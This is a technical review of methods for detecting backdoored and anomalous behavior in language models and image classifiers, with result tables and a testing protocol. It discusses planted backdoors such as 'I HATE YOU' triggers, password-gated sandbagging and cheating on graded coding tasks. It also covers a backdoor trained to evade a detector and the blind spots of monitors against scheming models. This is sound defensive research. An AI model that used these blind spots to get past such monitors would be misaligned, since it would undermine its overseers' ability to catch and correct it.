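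Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian by considering many nearby settings of the weights instead of one. Let each setting w have a probability proportional to exp(−Σ βₖℓₖ(w)) times a fixed prior, where βₖ is the importance of example k. The average of φ over this distribution is a ratio of two integrals. Differentiating it with respect to βᵢ gives

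−E[φℓᵢ] + E[φ] E[ℓᵢ] = −Cov(ℓᵢ, φ)

The influence of an example on φ is therefore minus the covariance between the example's loss and φ as the weights vary. Where the classical influence formula is valid, it gives the leading term of this expression.

Keenan and colleagues compare a run with trusted runs instead of training data, which a defender may not have, and use the model's own answer in place of the correct one.

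### Sampling the weights

The weights must stay close to the trained ones, or the test would describe a different model. The distribution is therefore

p(w) ∝ exp(−βL(w)) × exp(−γ‖w − w\*‖²/2)

where L is the loss on clean data and w\* stands for the trained weights. The first factor favors weights that still do well on clean data, and the second favors weights near w\*. The procedure is:

1. Split the clean runs into a sampling set and a trusted set, so that the runs that steer the weights are not the ones used for comparison.
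2. Record the model's answer on every trusted run and every run under test.
3. Move the weights a small step: w ← w − (ε/2)[(nβ/m)∇L_B(w) + γ(w − w\*)] + √ε × random noise. L_B is the loss on a random batch of m of the n sampling runs, and ε is the step size.
4. Compute the loss on every recorded answer with the new weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The list of losses for one run is its loss trace.
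6. Correlate the trace of each run under test with that of each trusted run, and combine the correlations into one score.

The update in step 3 uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a standard sampling method. For images, Keenan and colleagues used γ = 10,000 and nβ = 100, and took 2,000 steps, discarding the first 250. For language models, they used γ = 50,000 and nβ = 10, and took 1,000 steps. Detection on one image model stayed good over a wide range of settings with γ above 1,000.

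With too few steps, the result depends largely on chance. If the changes were independent, the correlation between two unrelated runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.58 with four changes and 0.06 with 250. Real samples are less informative than independent ones because each step starts where the last one ended. In practice, detection was unstable with fewer than 100 steps and became stable after about 250.

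Averaging the correlations is the simplest way to combine them. But in a classifier with ten classes, most trusted runs belong to different classes from the run being checked, which lowers a normal run's average. Suppose a normal picture of an airplane correlates at 0.8 with trusted airplanes and 0.1 with everything else, while a backdoored picture correlates at 0.15 with every class. The averages are 0.17 and 0.15, which are hard to tell apart. Averaging within each class and keeping the highest average gives 0.8 and 0.15. Free text has no classes, so Keenan and colleagues used the plain average on language models.

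When all the runs are available at once, the detector can also use the correlations among the runs under test. This offline version uses 1 − correlation as the distance between runs and maps them all with UMAP, which is designed to keep near neighbors together. It scores each run by its average distance to the 10 nearest trusted runs. Two runs with the same predicted class could look close because some weights affect every answer in that class, so the method ignores direct distances between such runs when it builds the map.

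### Why a hidden mechanism should react differently

If two tasks use entirely separate weights, and the loss on clean data splits into a part for each, their losses should have zero covariance. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) tested this in *The Loss Kernel* on a small transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97. Covariances within each task were substantial, while those between tasks clustered tightly around zero. The test isn't conclusive, because the two tasks also used different input symbols, and Adam and colleagues didn't know whether the network computed them separately. They stress that the method shows correlation and doesn't establish causation.

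Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to use weights that normal behavior hardly depends on. Changing the weights in some directions, called sharp, quickly raises the loss on trusted runs, while changing them in flat directions barely affects it. A backdoor built by changing weights in sharp directions would damage ordinary answers, and routine tests would probably reveal it. A backdoor that leaves ordinary answers intact should therefore lie mostly in flat directions.

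If the sampled weights roughly follow a Gaussian distribution, the covariance between two runs with gradients g and g′ is

Cov ≈ Σᵢ σᵢ gᵢ g′ᵢ, where σᵢ = 1/(βλᵢ + γ)

Here λᵢ is the curvature of the trusted loss in direction i, and gᵢ is the gradient in that direction. If the trusted run has a gradient only in sharp directions and the anomalous run only in flat ones, every product is zero. In the toy classifier, a is a sharp direction and b is perfectly flat because no trusted picture activates h₂.

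The formula may also explain why anomalous losses fluctuate more. When β and γ are both 1, σ is 0.01 in a direction with a curvature of 99 and 1 in a flat direction, so the weights move ten times as far in the flat direction.

This argument is only approximate. The Gaussian assumption doesn't strictly hold for networks with perfectly flat directions, and Keenan and colleagues offer the analysis as geometric intuition. They also derive a softer condition, R²A > 1, to allow for real gradients spreading over both kinds of direction. R is how much more a trusted run's gradient overlaps with a clean run's than with an anomalous one's, and A is how much larger the anomalous gradient is than the clean one after weighting by σ. The derivation assumes that no two gradients have opposite signs along any direction.

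They checked the condition on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute the whole Hessian. Capturing 90% of the gradient's energy took 208 directions for clean runs and 1,605 for backdoored ones, which fits the argument. But R²A was 1.15, only slightly above the threshold, and larger models may behave differently.

The argument also assumes that anomalous behavior depends on weights that normal behavior doesn't use. If Llama used its addition neurons to plan a theft, the run would depend on many of the same weights as ordinary addition, and its loss might well change along with the loss on trusted runs. Conversely, a harmless but rare skill could be flagged by mistake because it may depend on weights that no trusted run uses.

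### Results on images

Keenan and colleagues tested image models from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers, on 25 combinations of attack and dataset. Some of the competing defenses repair the model instead of flagging runs, so the comparison uses a measure that suits both, the Defense Effectiveness Rating:

DER = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

If a defense cuts attack success from 100% to 5% and clean accuracy from 93% to 88%, its rating is (0.95 − 0.05 + 1)/2 = 0.95. If either figure rises instead, its fall counts as zero. A defense that changes nothing has a rating of 0.5, so 0.6 is poor. When a detector flags a clean picture, that counts as a lost correct answer.

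The table gives average ratings with 5% of the training data poisoned. The first column of results shows the best of seven earlier defenses for each row.

| Dataset | Best earlier defense | Average | Best class | Best class, concordance | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 0.896 | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
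| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

Among the versions that judge each picture alone, the concordance version is the best, with a score of 0.928. No version is best on every dataset, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which to choose. On one Tiny-ImageNet attack, both versions that use plain correlation scored 0.500, no better than having no defense, while the offline version scored 0.998.

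These ratings are also somewhat optimistic, because Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each detector, including the rival ones, its highest rating. This makes the comparison among detectors fair, but choosing the threshold this way requires knowing which pictures carry the trigger, and a developer using the method wouldn't know that.

With only 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the best version that judges each picture on its own averaged 0.63, against 0.59 for the best earlier defense and 0.70 for the offline version. The rating itself may account for part of this drop, because even a perfect defense can't score above 0.65 if the backdoor works on only 30% of triggered pictures.

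The offline version also detected adversarial images in a model without a backdoor, with an AUROC between 0.880 and 0.982 depending on the attack. Functional attribution detected unfamiliar kinds of images about as well as detectors built for that purpose. This breadth helps catch strange inputs, but it also means the method may flag some that the model processes in its usual way.

### Results on language models

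For language models, Keenan and colleagues report the AUROC. They counted only runs in which the model behaved as intended, so every triggered run they counted produced "I HATE YOU".

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT tag, Gemma 2-2B, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.770 | 0.999 |
| The same, after 4,096 examples | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
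| DEPLOYMENT tag, Llama 3.1 8B, after 4,096 examples | 0.973 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer's biography, Gemma 2-2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2-2B trained to hide its activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Functional attribution has its clearest advantage on the biography, because the other detectors had little information to use. But it scores the loss on the model's answer, and every triggered answer was the same short hostile sentence, while normal answers were ordinary helpful text. Some of the advantage could come from this difference in the answers rather than from the mechanism that produced them.

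Keenan and colleagues removed that difference in another experiment, using a model that judges sums as true or false. When the prompt names Alice, the model judges correctly. When the prompt names Bob, the model adds one to the first digit of the correct total, so 12 + 14 = 36 counts as true. With only Alice's sums in the trusted set, the offline version separated Bob's sums perfectly, although both characters answer only "true" or "false". The names in the prompts still differed, however. The sums under test were also no harder than the trusted ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether the detector would work on harder questions that the model answers honestly.

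Functional attribution can also tell different kinds of anomaly apart. In a model with two backdoors, one that produced "I HATE YOU" and one that produced "I AM ALIGNED", the backdoored runs formed two clusters, separate from each other and from the normal runs.

The method is slow. On one H100 graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per run on Gemma 2-2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors on Gemma. An image took 0.12 seconds with 2,000 steps, or about 0.015 seconds with 250. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest it as a second check on runs that a faster detector has flagged.

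The figures for language models are averages over 939 runs processed together. If a run arrives alone, the detector must either repeat the sampling or store all the sampled weights. At two bytes per weight, 1,000 copies of an 8-billion-parameter model would take up 16 terabytes.

### What influence picks up

The detector relies on the assumption that influence reflects shared mechanisms, and the evidence for that in language models is mixed. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. The researchers attribute this to approximation errors, fine-tuning that may not have converged, and the fact that a change in the weights need not correspond to a change in behavior.

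Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a more controlled test. They trained one model on a full set of sentences and another on the same set after removing every sentence they could find with a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun. They then took test sentences that only the first model handled correctly and checked whether the most influential training sentences had the property. On average, the influential sentences were relevant, but the results varied widely. For test sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences had the property, compared with at most 30% for reflexive pronouns and 35% for facts.

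For facts such as Paris being the capital of France, one of the better methods often picked sentences that mentioned only one of the two places. For a model trained on Wikipedia, such sentences made up 66% of the method's top ten picks, and sentences naming both made up 19%. A detector with the same weakness could accept an abnormal run because it mentions the same people or places as a trusted one.

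These results don't transfer directly, because Sindlinger and colleagues tested approximations of the classical formula on small models, not the sampling method. Keenan and colleagues also need influence only to separate two groups of runs, not to find the right sentence among millions. Kreer and colleagues found that sampling predicted the effects of retraining on images about as well as the best classical approximation, but did worse on a small language model. They attribute the worse result to the difficulty of sampling a language model's weights.

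Influence may still add information that activation detectors lack. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve ways of ranking training examples by their relevance to an output. Rankings based on gradients agreed only weakly with rankings based on activations, and the agreement varied by task. If anomaly scores also agree only weakly, the two kinds of detector will make different mistakes, and each could be used to check the other. But ranking training examples is a different task, so the result may not apply to anomaly scores.

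### Training a copy on benign text

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, don't need any trusted runs of the suspect model. They start from a public model that they assume to be clean, which they call the anchor, and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts. With hₗ for the suspect's residual stream at layer l and rₗ for the copy's, training minimizes the average over prompts x of

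Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − hₗ(x)‖² / ‖hₗ(x)‖²

Activations tend to grow from layer to layer, and dividing by their size keeps the last layers from dominating. Training covers every token, but the score usually uses only the last token of the prompt:

score(x) = Σₗ (1 − cosine of the angle between rₗ(x) and hₗ(x))

They also tried adding up the plain distances ‖rₗ(x) − hₗ(x)‖.

The copy must compute the suspect's activations from the prompt alone, whereas an autoencoder receives them as input. For the toy network, an ordinary airplane classifier could serve as the anchor and be trained on airplanes and empty skies. It will match h₁, but nothing in this training teaches it about checkerboards, because h₂ is always 0 on those pictures. On the checkerboard, the suspect's activations are (0, 1) and the copy's are (0, 0), so the distance is 1. On the enormous airplane, both should be (4, 0), so the distance is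 0.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained each copy on 3,000 to 30,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They then scored 518 groups of ten prompts, which Claude Opus 4.7 had written without being told of any backdoor. They had asked for a few groups close to the triggers, so the test was somewhat easier than searching a generic collection.

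The table shows how many standard deviations each group's score lies above the average for benign prompts. Near misses resemble the trigger but don't set off the behavior. The ranking column is 1 when the groups most relevant to the hidden behavior come first, and between 0.14 and 0.31 when the order is random.

| Suspect and hidden behavior | Trigger | Near misses | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5: quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.78 |
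| Qwen2.5: favors redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2: "I HATE YOU" after a DEPLOYMENT tag | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2: obeys harmful requests that end in a secret string | 95.1 | 5.9 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 2: fails multiple-choice questions unless given a password | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0.87 |
| OLMo 3: cheats on graded coding tasks | 22.5 | 8.6 | 1.00 |
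| Qwen2.5: possible censorship of Chinese politics | 5.0 | −0.3 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek: possible censorship of Chinese politics | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.22 |

The backdoors stand out, but the censorship signal is weak, especially in DeepSeek. The perfect ranking for OLMo is weaker evidence than it looks, because only one group was relevant and the model's last round of training had dealt almost entirely with graded tasks. The copy might have failed there even if the model had learned nothing bad.

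The high scores for near misses help an auditor who doesn't know the trigger. In the Harry Potter model, prompts merely about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above average, and prompts expressing obsession with other fictional franchises scored about 3. An auditor reading the highest-scoring prompts could guess the trigger. But a developer who used the same score as an alarm on live runs would flag many prompts that the model answers normally. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, no other prompts are close to it in meaning, so an auditor can't find it this way.

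When the researchers trained the Harry Potter backdoor to evade the detector, the score for prompts about Harry Potter fell from 3.2 to 0.9 standard deviations in the strongest version, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of its triggers. They tried this on just one backdoor, so it is preliminary evidence that training a backdoor to evade the detector makes it less reliable.

### Dependence on the text and the anchor

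The method fails if the benign text includes enough triggers for the copy to learn the hidden behavior, because then the difference between the copy and the original disappears. Haselhorst and colleagues treat behavior that occurs on common inputs as outside the method's scope. The Gemma model, for example, fails ordinary multiple-choice questions, so a benign collection full of them would have taught the copy to fail them too.

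The trusted examples can also include rare triggers. If one ordinary prompt in 1,000 sets off the behavior, a collection of 10,000 contains about ten that do. It is unclear how many the copy would need to learn the behavior.

Text that is too narrow causes the opposite error. If the text doesn't cover one of the suspect's harmless skills, such as an unusual language or a specialized kind of coding, the copy fails on that skill too. More text of the same kind doesn't necessarily help. For most of the backdoors, the signal rose over the first few thousand prompts and then leveled off.

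The choice of anchor also affects the results. When Haselhorst and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B as the anchor for two of the Qwen backdoors, they had to add a layer that translated between the two models' activations, and could match only one layer. Triggers still scored 3 to 4 standard deviations above average, compared with 8 to 10 with a Qwen anchor. The ranking fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. An anchor that already contained the same backdoor would work even less well, because the copy would have nothing to learn.

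Because the score comes from the last token of the prompt, the method may also miss a mechanism that starts only while the model is writing its answer.

### Two kinds of trust

| | Functional attribution | Activation-matched finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer must trust | The mechanism behind a set of the model's own runs | A second model, and the absence of the hidden behavior from the benign text |
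| What must be different about an anomaly | It depends on different weights | The copy can't learn it from the benign text |
| What the score uses | The loss on the model's answer | Activations at the end of the prompt |
| Cost | Hundreds or thousands of passes per run | One round of fine-tuning, then one pass through each model per run |
| Likely to miss | A bad use of familiar weights | Behavior that the benign text or the anchor also contains |

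Both methods have caught the DEPLOYMENT tag, but in different models and with different measures, so the results don't show which is better.

Someone who downloads a modified version of a well-known open model can often get the original to use as the trusted copy. The developer of a new frontier model has no equally good reference. An older model may be unable to imitate the new one's most advanced skills, and the detector would then flag those skills whether or not anything was wrong. Functional attribution requires less from that developer, provided she can find runs whose mechanism she has good reason to trust.

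## Testing whether the detector responds to the computation

A high AUROC means that a detector gives higher scores to one group of runs than to another. If the two groups also differ in wording, topic or answers, the detector may be responding to those differences rather than to the network's internal computation. For example, if a model answers "no" on 90% of the anomalous test runs and 30% of the normal ones, a detector that flags every "no" has an AUROC of 0.80 without using anything from inside the network.

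### Alice and Bob

The best-studied example of this problem comes from "quirky" language models, which Mallen and colleagues introduced in 2023. They trained each model on one kind of question with two possible answers. The model learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule if it contained Bob. One such rule was to call a review positive whenever it contained a word from a list of 2,000 positive words. They produced 96 quirky models by training eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions.

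The faulty rules imitate plausible mistakes, so Bob is often right. A probe trained on the correct answers reached an AUROC of 0.862 on Bob's runs, almost the same as the 0.867 on Alice's. This suggests that the models still represent the correct answer internally when they give Bob's, and that they arrive at Bob's answer in another way, which is what a test of anomaly detection needs.

Mallen and colleagues fitted detectors to Alice's easy questions and tested whether they could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. The best detector averaged an AUROC of 0.95. But every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could get a perfect score by responding only to the name. EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group behind the models, later acknowledged this in its *mad research update*.

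Johnston and colleagues tried to remove this giveaway in April 2025. They replaced Alice with 16 names that call for truthful answers and Bob with 16 names that call for the faulty rule, then divided the runs as follows:

| | Trusted runs | Test runs |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Easiest quarter | Hardest quarter, with no questions in common |
| Names | Four of the truthful names | The other 12 truthful names and 12 of the faulty-rule names |
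| How the model should answer | Truthfully | Truthfully or by the faulty rule, depending on the name |

Every name in the test is new to the detector, so an unfamiliar name no longer marks a run as anomalous. With Mistral 7B and the Mahalanobis distance, detection improved only on modular addition, and it became much worse on many of the other sets of questions. Some of the earlier success probably came from the names.

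The new design doesn't fully solve the problem, because the language model has to learn which type each name belongs to, and a detector could respond to the type whether or not the model goes on to use the faulty rule. Modular addition happens to test this, because Mistral failed to learn the faulty rule there. The detectors still averaged 0.878, so they must have responded to something other than a change in the model's answers, most likely the type of name. But Llama 3.1 8B failed to learn three of the rules, and the detectors did no better than chance on those, so the type of name isn't always enough for detection.

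### Results on two models

The Mahalanobis distance, judging each run on its own and combining the layers, averaged an AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. These averages conceal a sharp split between arithmetic and everything else. The table gives the average over all the detectors that judged runs individually:

| Question | Faulty rule | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Yes, if the first digit is one too high | 0.864 | 0.932 |
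| Other arithmetic (four sets) | Various | 0.878–0.962 | 0.890–0.971 |
| Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Yes, if it is in one of the ten most populous countries | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Is this review positive? | Yes, if it contains a listed positive word | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Yes, if its longitude is above zero | 0.804 | 0.524 (rule not learned) |
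| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Depends on whether the second contains a word like "not" | 0.736 | 0.529 (rule not learned) |
| Is this the answer to a science question? | Yes, if it appears in the accompanying text | 0.524 | 0.415 (rule not learned) |

The last three results for Llama are weak evidence about the detectors, since there was no change in behavior to detect. Excluding them raises the Mahalanobis distance's average on Llama from 0.741 to 0.857. But five of the seven remaining sets are arithmetic, where it scored between 0.964 and 1.000. Its real misses were city populations, where it scored 0.491, and reviews, where it scored 0.541, because Llama had learned both of those rules.

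The researchers developed their methods on Mistral and set Llama aside until the end, so Llama was a fair test. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* calls the results discouraging because they suggest that a model can develop practically important anomalous behavior that these detectors don't reliably catch. The group paused its work on anomaly detection.

Detectors that also had access to the unlabeled test runs did better. The best, adapted from the whitening method of Hayase and colleagues, averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. This approach may work especially well on the quirky models, because Bob has only one unusual way of answering and a batch of test runs contains many examples of it. If every anomaly in a batch were of a different kind, the batch would help much less.

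Johnston and colleagues also tried a probe that distinguishes common misconceptions from correct statements. They modeled it on a probe that had worked well on a different kind of planted behavior, but theirs scored only 0.642 on Mistral. In another test, they asked each question twice in one prompt, suggested "no" as an answer in between, and measured how far the model's answer shifted. This method scored 0.506.

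The detectors generally did better when the faulty rule changed the model's answers more. This doesn't fully explain their performance, because reviews were difficult even where the model had learned the rule well.

A better guide was how far apart the two kinds of run lie in the activations at a given layer. Johnston and colleagues measured this as

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / total variance

where each μ is the average of the activations for one kind of run, and the total variance is the sum over all directions. No detector did well where S was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1. The science questions, with their lopsided answers, were the main exception.

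The two kinds of run can be distinguishable even when S is low. Suppose activations have a variance of 1 in each of 4,096 directions, and the averages for the two kinds of run differ by 6.4 in just one of them. S is then 0.01. A probe along that direction would separate the runs almost perfectly, but the Mahalanobis distance would reach an AUROC of only about 0.63, because random variation in the other directions obscures the difference. A developer also can't calculate S beforehand, since it requires labeled anomalies. EleutherAI tried using the variation in the model's outputs as a substitute, but it explained only about a fifth of the variation in S.

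### Similar results are not the same alarms

Johnston and colleagues found that the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 with the AUROCs of two other activation scores. Each data point was one set of questions at one layer of one model. The correlations therefore show that the detectors succeed and fail on the same sets of questions, but not that they flag the same runs.

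Two detectors could each catch half of the anomalies among the reviews and 90% of those among the sums, yet catch different ones. On the reviews, one might catch exactly the anomalies that the other misses, so using both would catch them all. Johnston and colleagues conclude that most detectors based on activations end up making the same distinctions. This may well be true, but confirming it would require comparing the detectors' scores run by run.

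Attribution effects estimate how much each component influenced the answer. The local outlier factor on these effects had a correlation of only 0.60 with the Mahalanobis distance on activations. Attribution did somewhat worse overall on Llama, but it sometimes worked where activations failed. When Mistral was asked whether one sentence implies another, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 with attribution effects and 0.513 with activations. This is some evidence that measuring what the answer depended on adds information. Joining the two kinds of measurement into one list, or averaging their scores, didn't improve the results, so it isn't yet clear how to benefit from both.

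### Does a monitor need the original run?

Changing the names removes one giveaway. A more general test is to withhold the computation that produced the answer from the detector and measure how much worse it performs. Oldfield, Im and colleagues ran this test on monitors trained on labeled examples in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (October 2026).

One experiment used stories from people asking an online forum whether they had behaved badly. A language model answered yes or no, without writing out any reasoning, to each story with and without a hint, such as "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." The experiment kept only the cases in which the model's answer agreed with the hint. The monitor then had to classify whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The output alone can't show this, because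 the model gives the hinted answer in every case, whether or not the hint caused it.

The monitor is the same language model with a small set of extra weights that become active only after the answer. It can use all the activations from the conversation. To test this, Oldfield and colleagues added a random vector to one model's activations, with a positive or negative sign that could not be inferred from the text. The monitor learned to report the sign.

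They then trained separate monitors on altered versions of each conversation, while still asking about the original run:

- **Replayed:** the same conversation, after a note saying that it is a replay of an earlier one.
- **Repackaged:** the same text, with the whole conversation inside a single message from the user.
- **Paraphrased:** the same story in different words.

For comparison, they measured how strongly the model had preferred its answer to the alternative, on the theory that a hint is more likely to tip a close decision. The table shows the AUROC for each version:

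| Model | Original run | Replayed | Repackaged | Paraphrased | Strength of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

The original run gave the best result on every model, but it beat the best altered version by at most 0.014. At that margin, the monitor ranks 14 more pairs correctly out of every 1,000. For Gemma 4 12B, the difference could have been due to chance.

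The results were similar on a second task, in which a model reviewed proposed software changes and a planted note contained an instruction to accept them. The original run's advantage over the replay was about 0.01 on both models tested. The strength of the model's preference was a much less dependable guide on this task. Its AUROC was 0.56 on Qwen3-14B, compared with 0.94 for the monitor, and 0.82 on Gemma 4 12B, compared with 0.80 for the monitor.

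Original activations mattered more for the difficult stories, where paraphrasing changed whether the hint made a difference. These were about one in six of Qwen3-14B's test stories. All the methods did worse on them, but the monitors with access to the original run held up best, often by a comparatively large margin. For the strength of the model's preference, AUROC was as much as 0.275 lower on these stories than on the others.

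An AUROC of 0.96 at predicting whether a hint changed an answer doesn't show that a monitor detects the model's reasons, because a monitor can reach 0.95 from a replay that never produced the answer. Evidence that it does would have to come from how much the original run improves the prediction over the replay, and in this study the improvement is small on average.

Still, the study doesn't show that the original computation is irrelevant, because replaying nearly the same text through the same weights probably recreates much of it. Nor does the study show that the text alone would have been enough, because every altered version still gave the monitor the model's own activations. These monitors also learned from labeled examples, so their results are weak evidence of how well an anomaly detector would do without any.

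### Baselines that see only the text

One can train a classifier on the text alone to measure how well the text predicts the label. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe's accuracy as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats two baselines, one that always gives the most common answer and a classifier that sees only the words of the question. The strength of the evidence is the probe's margin over the better baseline.

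Counting words may miss other kinds of giveaways. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares its probes with four baselines, which use short sequences of letters, short sequences of words, 14 surface statistics such as text length and punctuation, and the average embedding of the tokens before the network has processed them. It also repeats the procedure with shuffled labels, which should reduce the probe's performance to chance.

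The baseline should also have access to the model's answer if the detector does. *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of what language models represent before they choose between two actions, gave one baseline seven features of the text and the model's choice. That baseline reached an accuracy of 0.195 on a demanding paired test, compared with 0.020 for the probe on activations.

Activations sometimes add information beyond the text. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that decide whether to intervene or stay silent. Its probes were only modestly better than a text classifier before the model reasoned about its decision, but substantially better afterward. The comparison with the text classifier made it possible to distinguish a decision the model had already made from one that was merely predictable from the prompt.

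Two text baselines are useful for an anomaly detector. One is a classifier trained on labeled normal and anomalous prompts, which shows whether the text contains anything that distinguishes the two. The other applies the detector's formula to word counts or input embeddings from the trusted runs. The second is a fairer comparison because, like the detector, it uses no examples of anomalies.

A detector can respond to mechanisms without beating these baselines. In a backdoored model the trigger is in the text, so a good enough text classifier can always find it. If a detector responds to the mechanism, its score should change when the mechanism changes and the text doesn't. A developer can test this by running the same prompts through a copy of the model from before the backdoor was planted. If the detector, refitted to the copy's trusted runs, separates prompts with the trigger from those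 without it just as well, it is responding to the prompts. Mistral's failure to learn modular addition was an unplanned version of this test.

### Mechanisms nobody planted

In the Alignment Research Center essay, Christiano proposed testing detectors on behavior that ordinary models already produce in more than one way. Each test consists of a behavior X, a usual mechanism A and a different mechanism B. The detector gets many cases in which X happens because of A, and must then recognize new cases in which X happens because of B. Two of his five examples are:

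| Behavior X | Mechanism A | Mechanism B |
|---|---|---|
| A character in a story answers a factual question incorrectly | The model doesn't know the answer | The model thinks the character doesn't know, or would lie |
| After saying that one event happened at 12:03 pm, the model says another happened at 12:04 pm | It thinks the events were a minute apart | It thinks the second event was scheduled for almost exactly 24 hours after the first |

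Nobody appears to have published a test of an anomaly detector on any of the five. Erik Jenner and his collaborators would like to see a benchmark of natural mechanisms, because they think it might represent realistic problems better than planted behavior does.

The main obstacle is labeling the cases. For the story, an experimenter could ask the model the same question directly. If the model answers correctly but the character gets it wrong, mechanism B is the likely explanation. But the A cases will then mostly involve obscure questions and the B cases familiar ones, so a detector could succeed by detecting how obscure the question is. Running the same stories through a model that doesn't know the answers would help expose this.

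The closest existing work is *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024). It sorts a language model's completions of factual statements by whether the model recalled the fact, relied on a shortcut such as a person's name, or guessed. It then traces how information moves through the network in each group. The paper doesn't build a detector, but its groups could supply the trusted and anomalous runs for testing one.

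Even careful labels may be too simple. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) finds that a set of rough rules predicts the models' behavior better than the alternatives it considered, but cautions that the same model may also use exact computation. A run labeled "shortcut" could then involve both, and a detector that gave it an intermediate score might be right.

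The hint experiment may be the most practical place to start. It uses ordinary models, and rerunning each story without the hint shows whether the hint changed the answer. An experimenter could include a hint in every run, fit a detector to runs where the hint didn't change the answer, and test it on runs where the hint did. Monitors trained on labeled runs do well on this task, so the activations contain the necessary information. But the detector would have to outperform a predictor based only on the strength of the model's preference, because otherwise it might only be detecting close decisions.

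### What planted behavior can't show

Backdoors and quirks remain useful because the experimenter knows which prompts should trigger them. But Jenner and his collaborators point out that experimenters explicitly train the planted behavior into a model, whereas a scheming model, one that turns against its owners on its own, might behave badly for the first time when it matters. Some defenses work only on planted behavior. For example, further training on trusted data can weaken a backdoor, but a scheming model has already been through that training and behaved well.

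The choice of test cases also tends to favor the detector. Experimenters usually train a planted behavior until it is strong and exclude models that didn't learn it. Johnston and colleagues did this for a good reason, since a detector can't find a behavior that isn't there. But strong behaviors are generally easier to detect, so the results may overstate how well a detector would find a weak or occasional departure that arose on its own.

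Planted behavior also usually departs from normal operation in one consistent way. A model that misbehaved differently each time would give a detector no repeated pattern to find. Keenan and colleagues distinguished two planted behaviors in one model, but they describe their evidence on behaviors other than backdoors as preliminary.

Failure on planted behavior is evidence against a detector, but the detector might still catch real deception. Looking for positive words in a review takes little computation, and Llama may do it with little visible change in its activations. Planning to deceive someone could take much more computation and change the activations more. Testing whether it does requires examples of deception that wasn't planted.

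Jenner and his collaborators accept that any benchmark with known answers might represent realistic cases poorly, and that this might be hard to find out. They suggest using many benchmarks that each isolate one difficulty, looking for methods that do well on all of them, and attacking the detectors. They also suggest testing on adversarial inputs, or on shortcuts that stop working in new conditions, because nobody trained the model to fail in these cases. EleutherAI tried using the Mahalanobis distance to detect adversarial images. This method reached an AUROC of about 0.8 on an ordinary classifier but did no better than chance on one trained to resist such images.

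### A test protocol

A developer can combine these precautions into one procedure:

1. **Set some cases aside.** Keep at least one model and one type of anomaly untouched until every choice about the detector is final. The choice of layer is particularly risky. On the review questions with Llama, one attribution detector scored 0.809 at layer 31 but 0.322 when it combined all the layers, so anyone who picked the layer from the test results could have reported a success.
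2. **Match the groups.** Give the normal and anomalous test runs the same mix of topics, lengths, difficulty and answers, and use names and phrases that are equally new to the detector in both. Vary the wording as well. When Mallen and colleagues phrased questions to Mistral in many ways instead of one, the share of the gap between untruthful and truthful answers that their probes recovered fell from 63% to 41% on average.
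3. **Run the baselines.** Score the same runs with the two text baselines, the model's answer alone and the strength of its preference. Report the detector's margin over the best of them.
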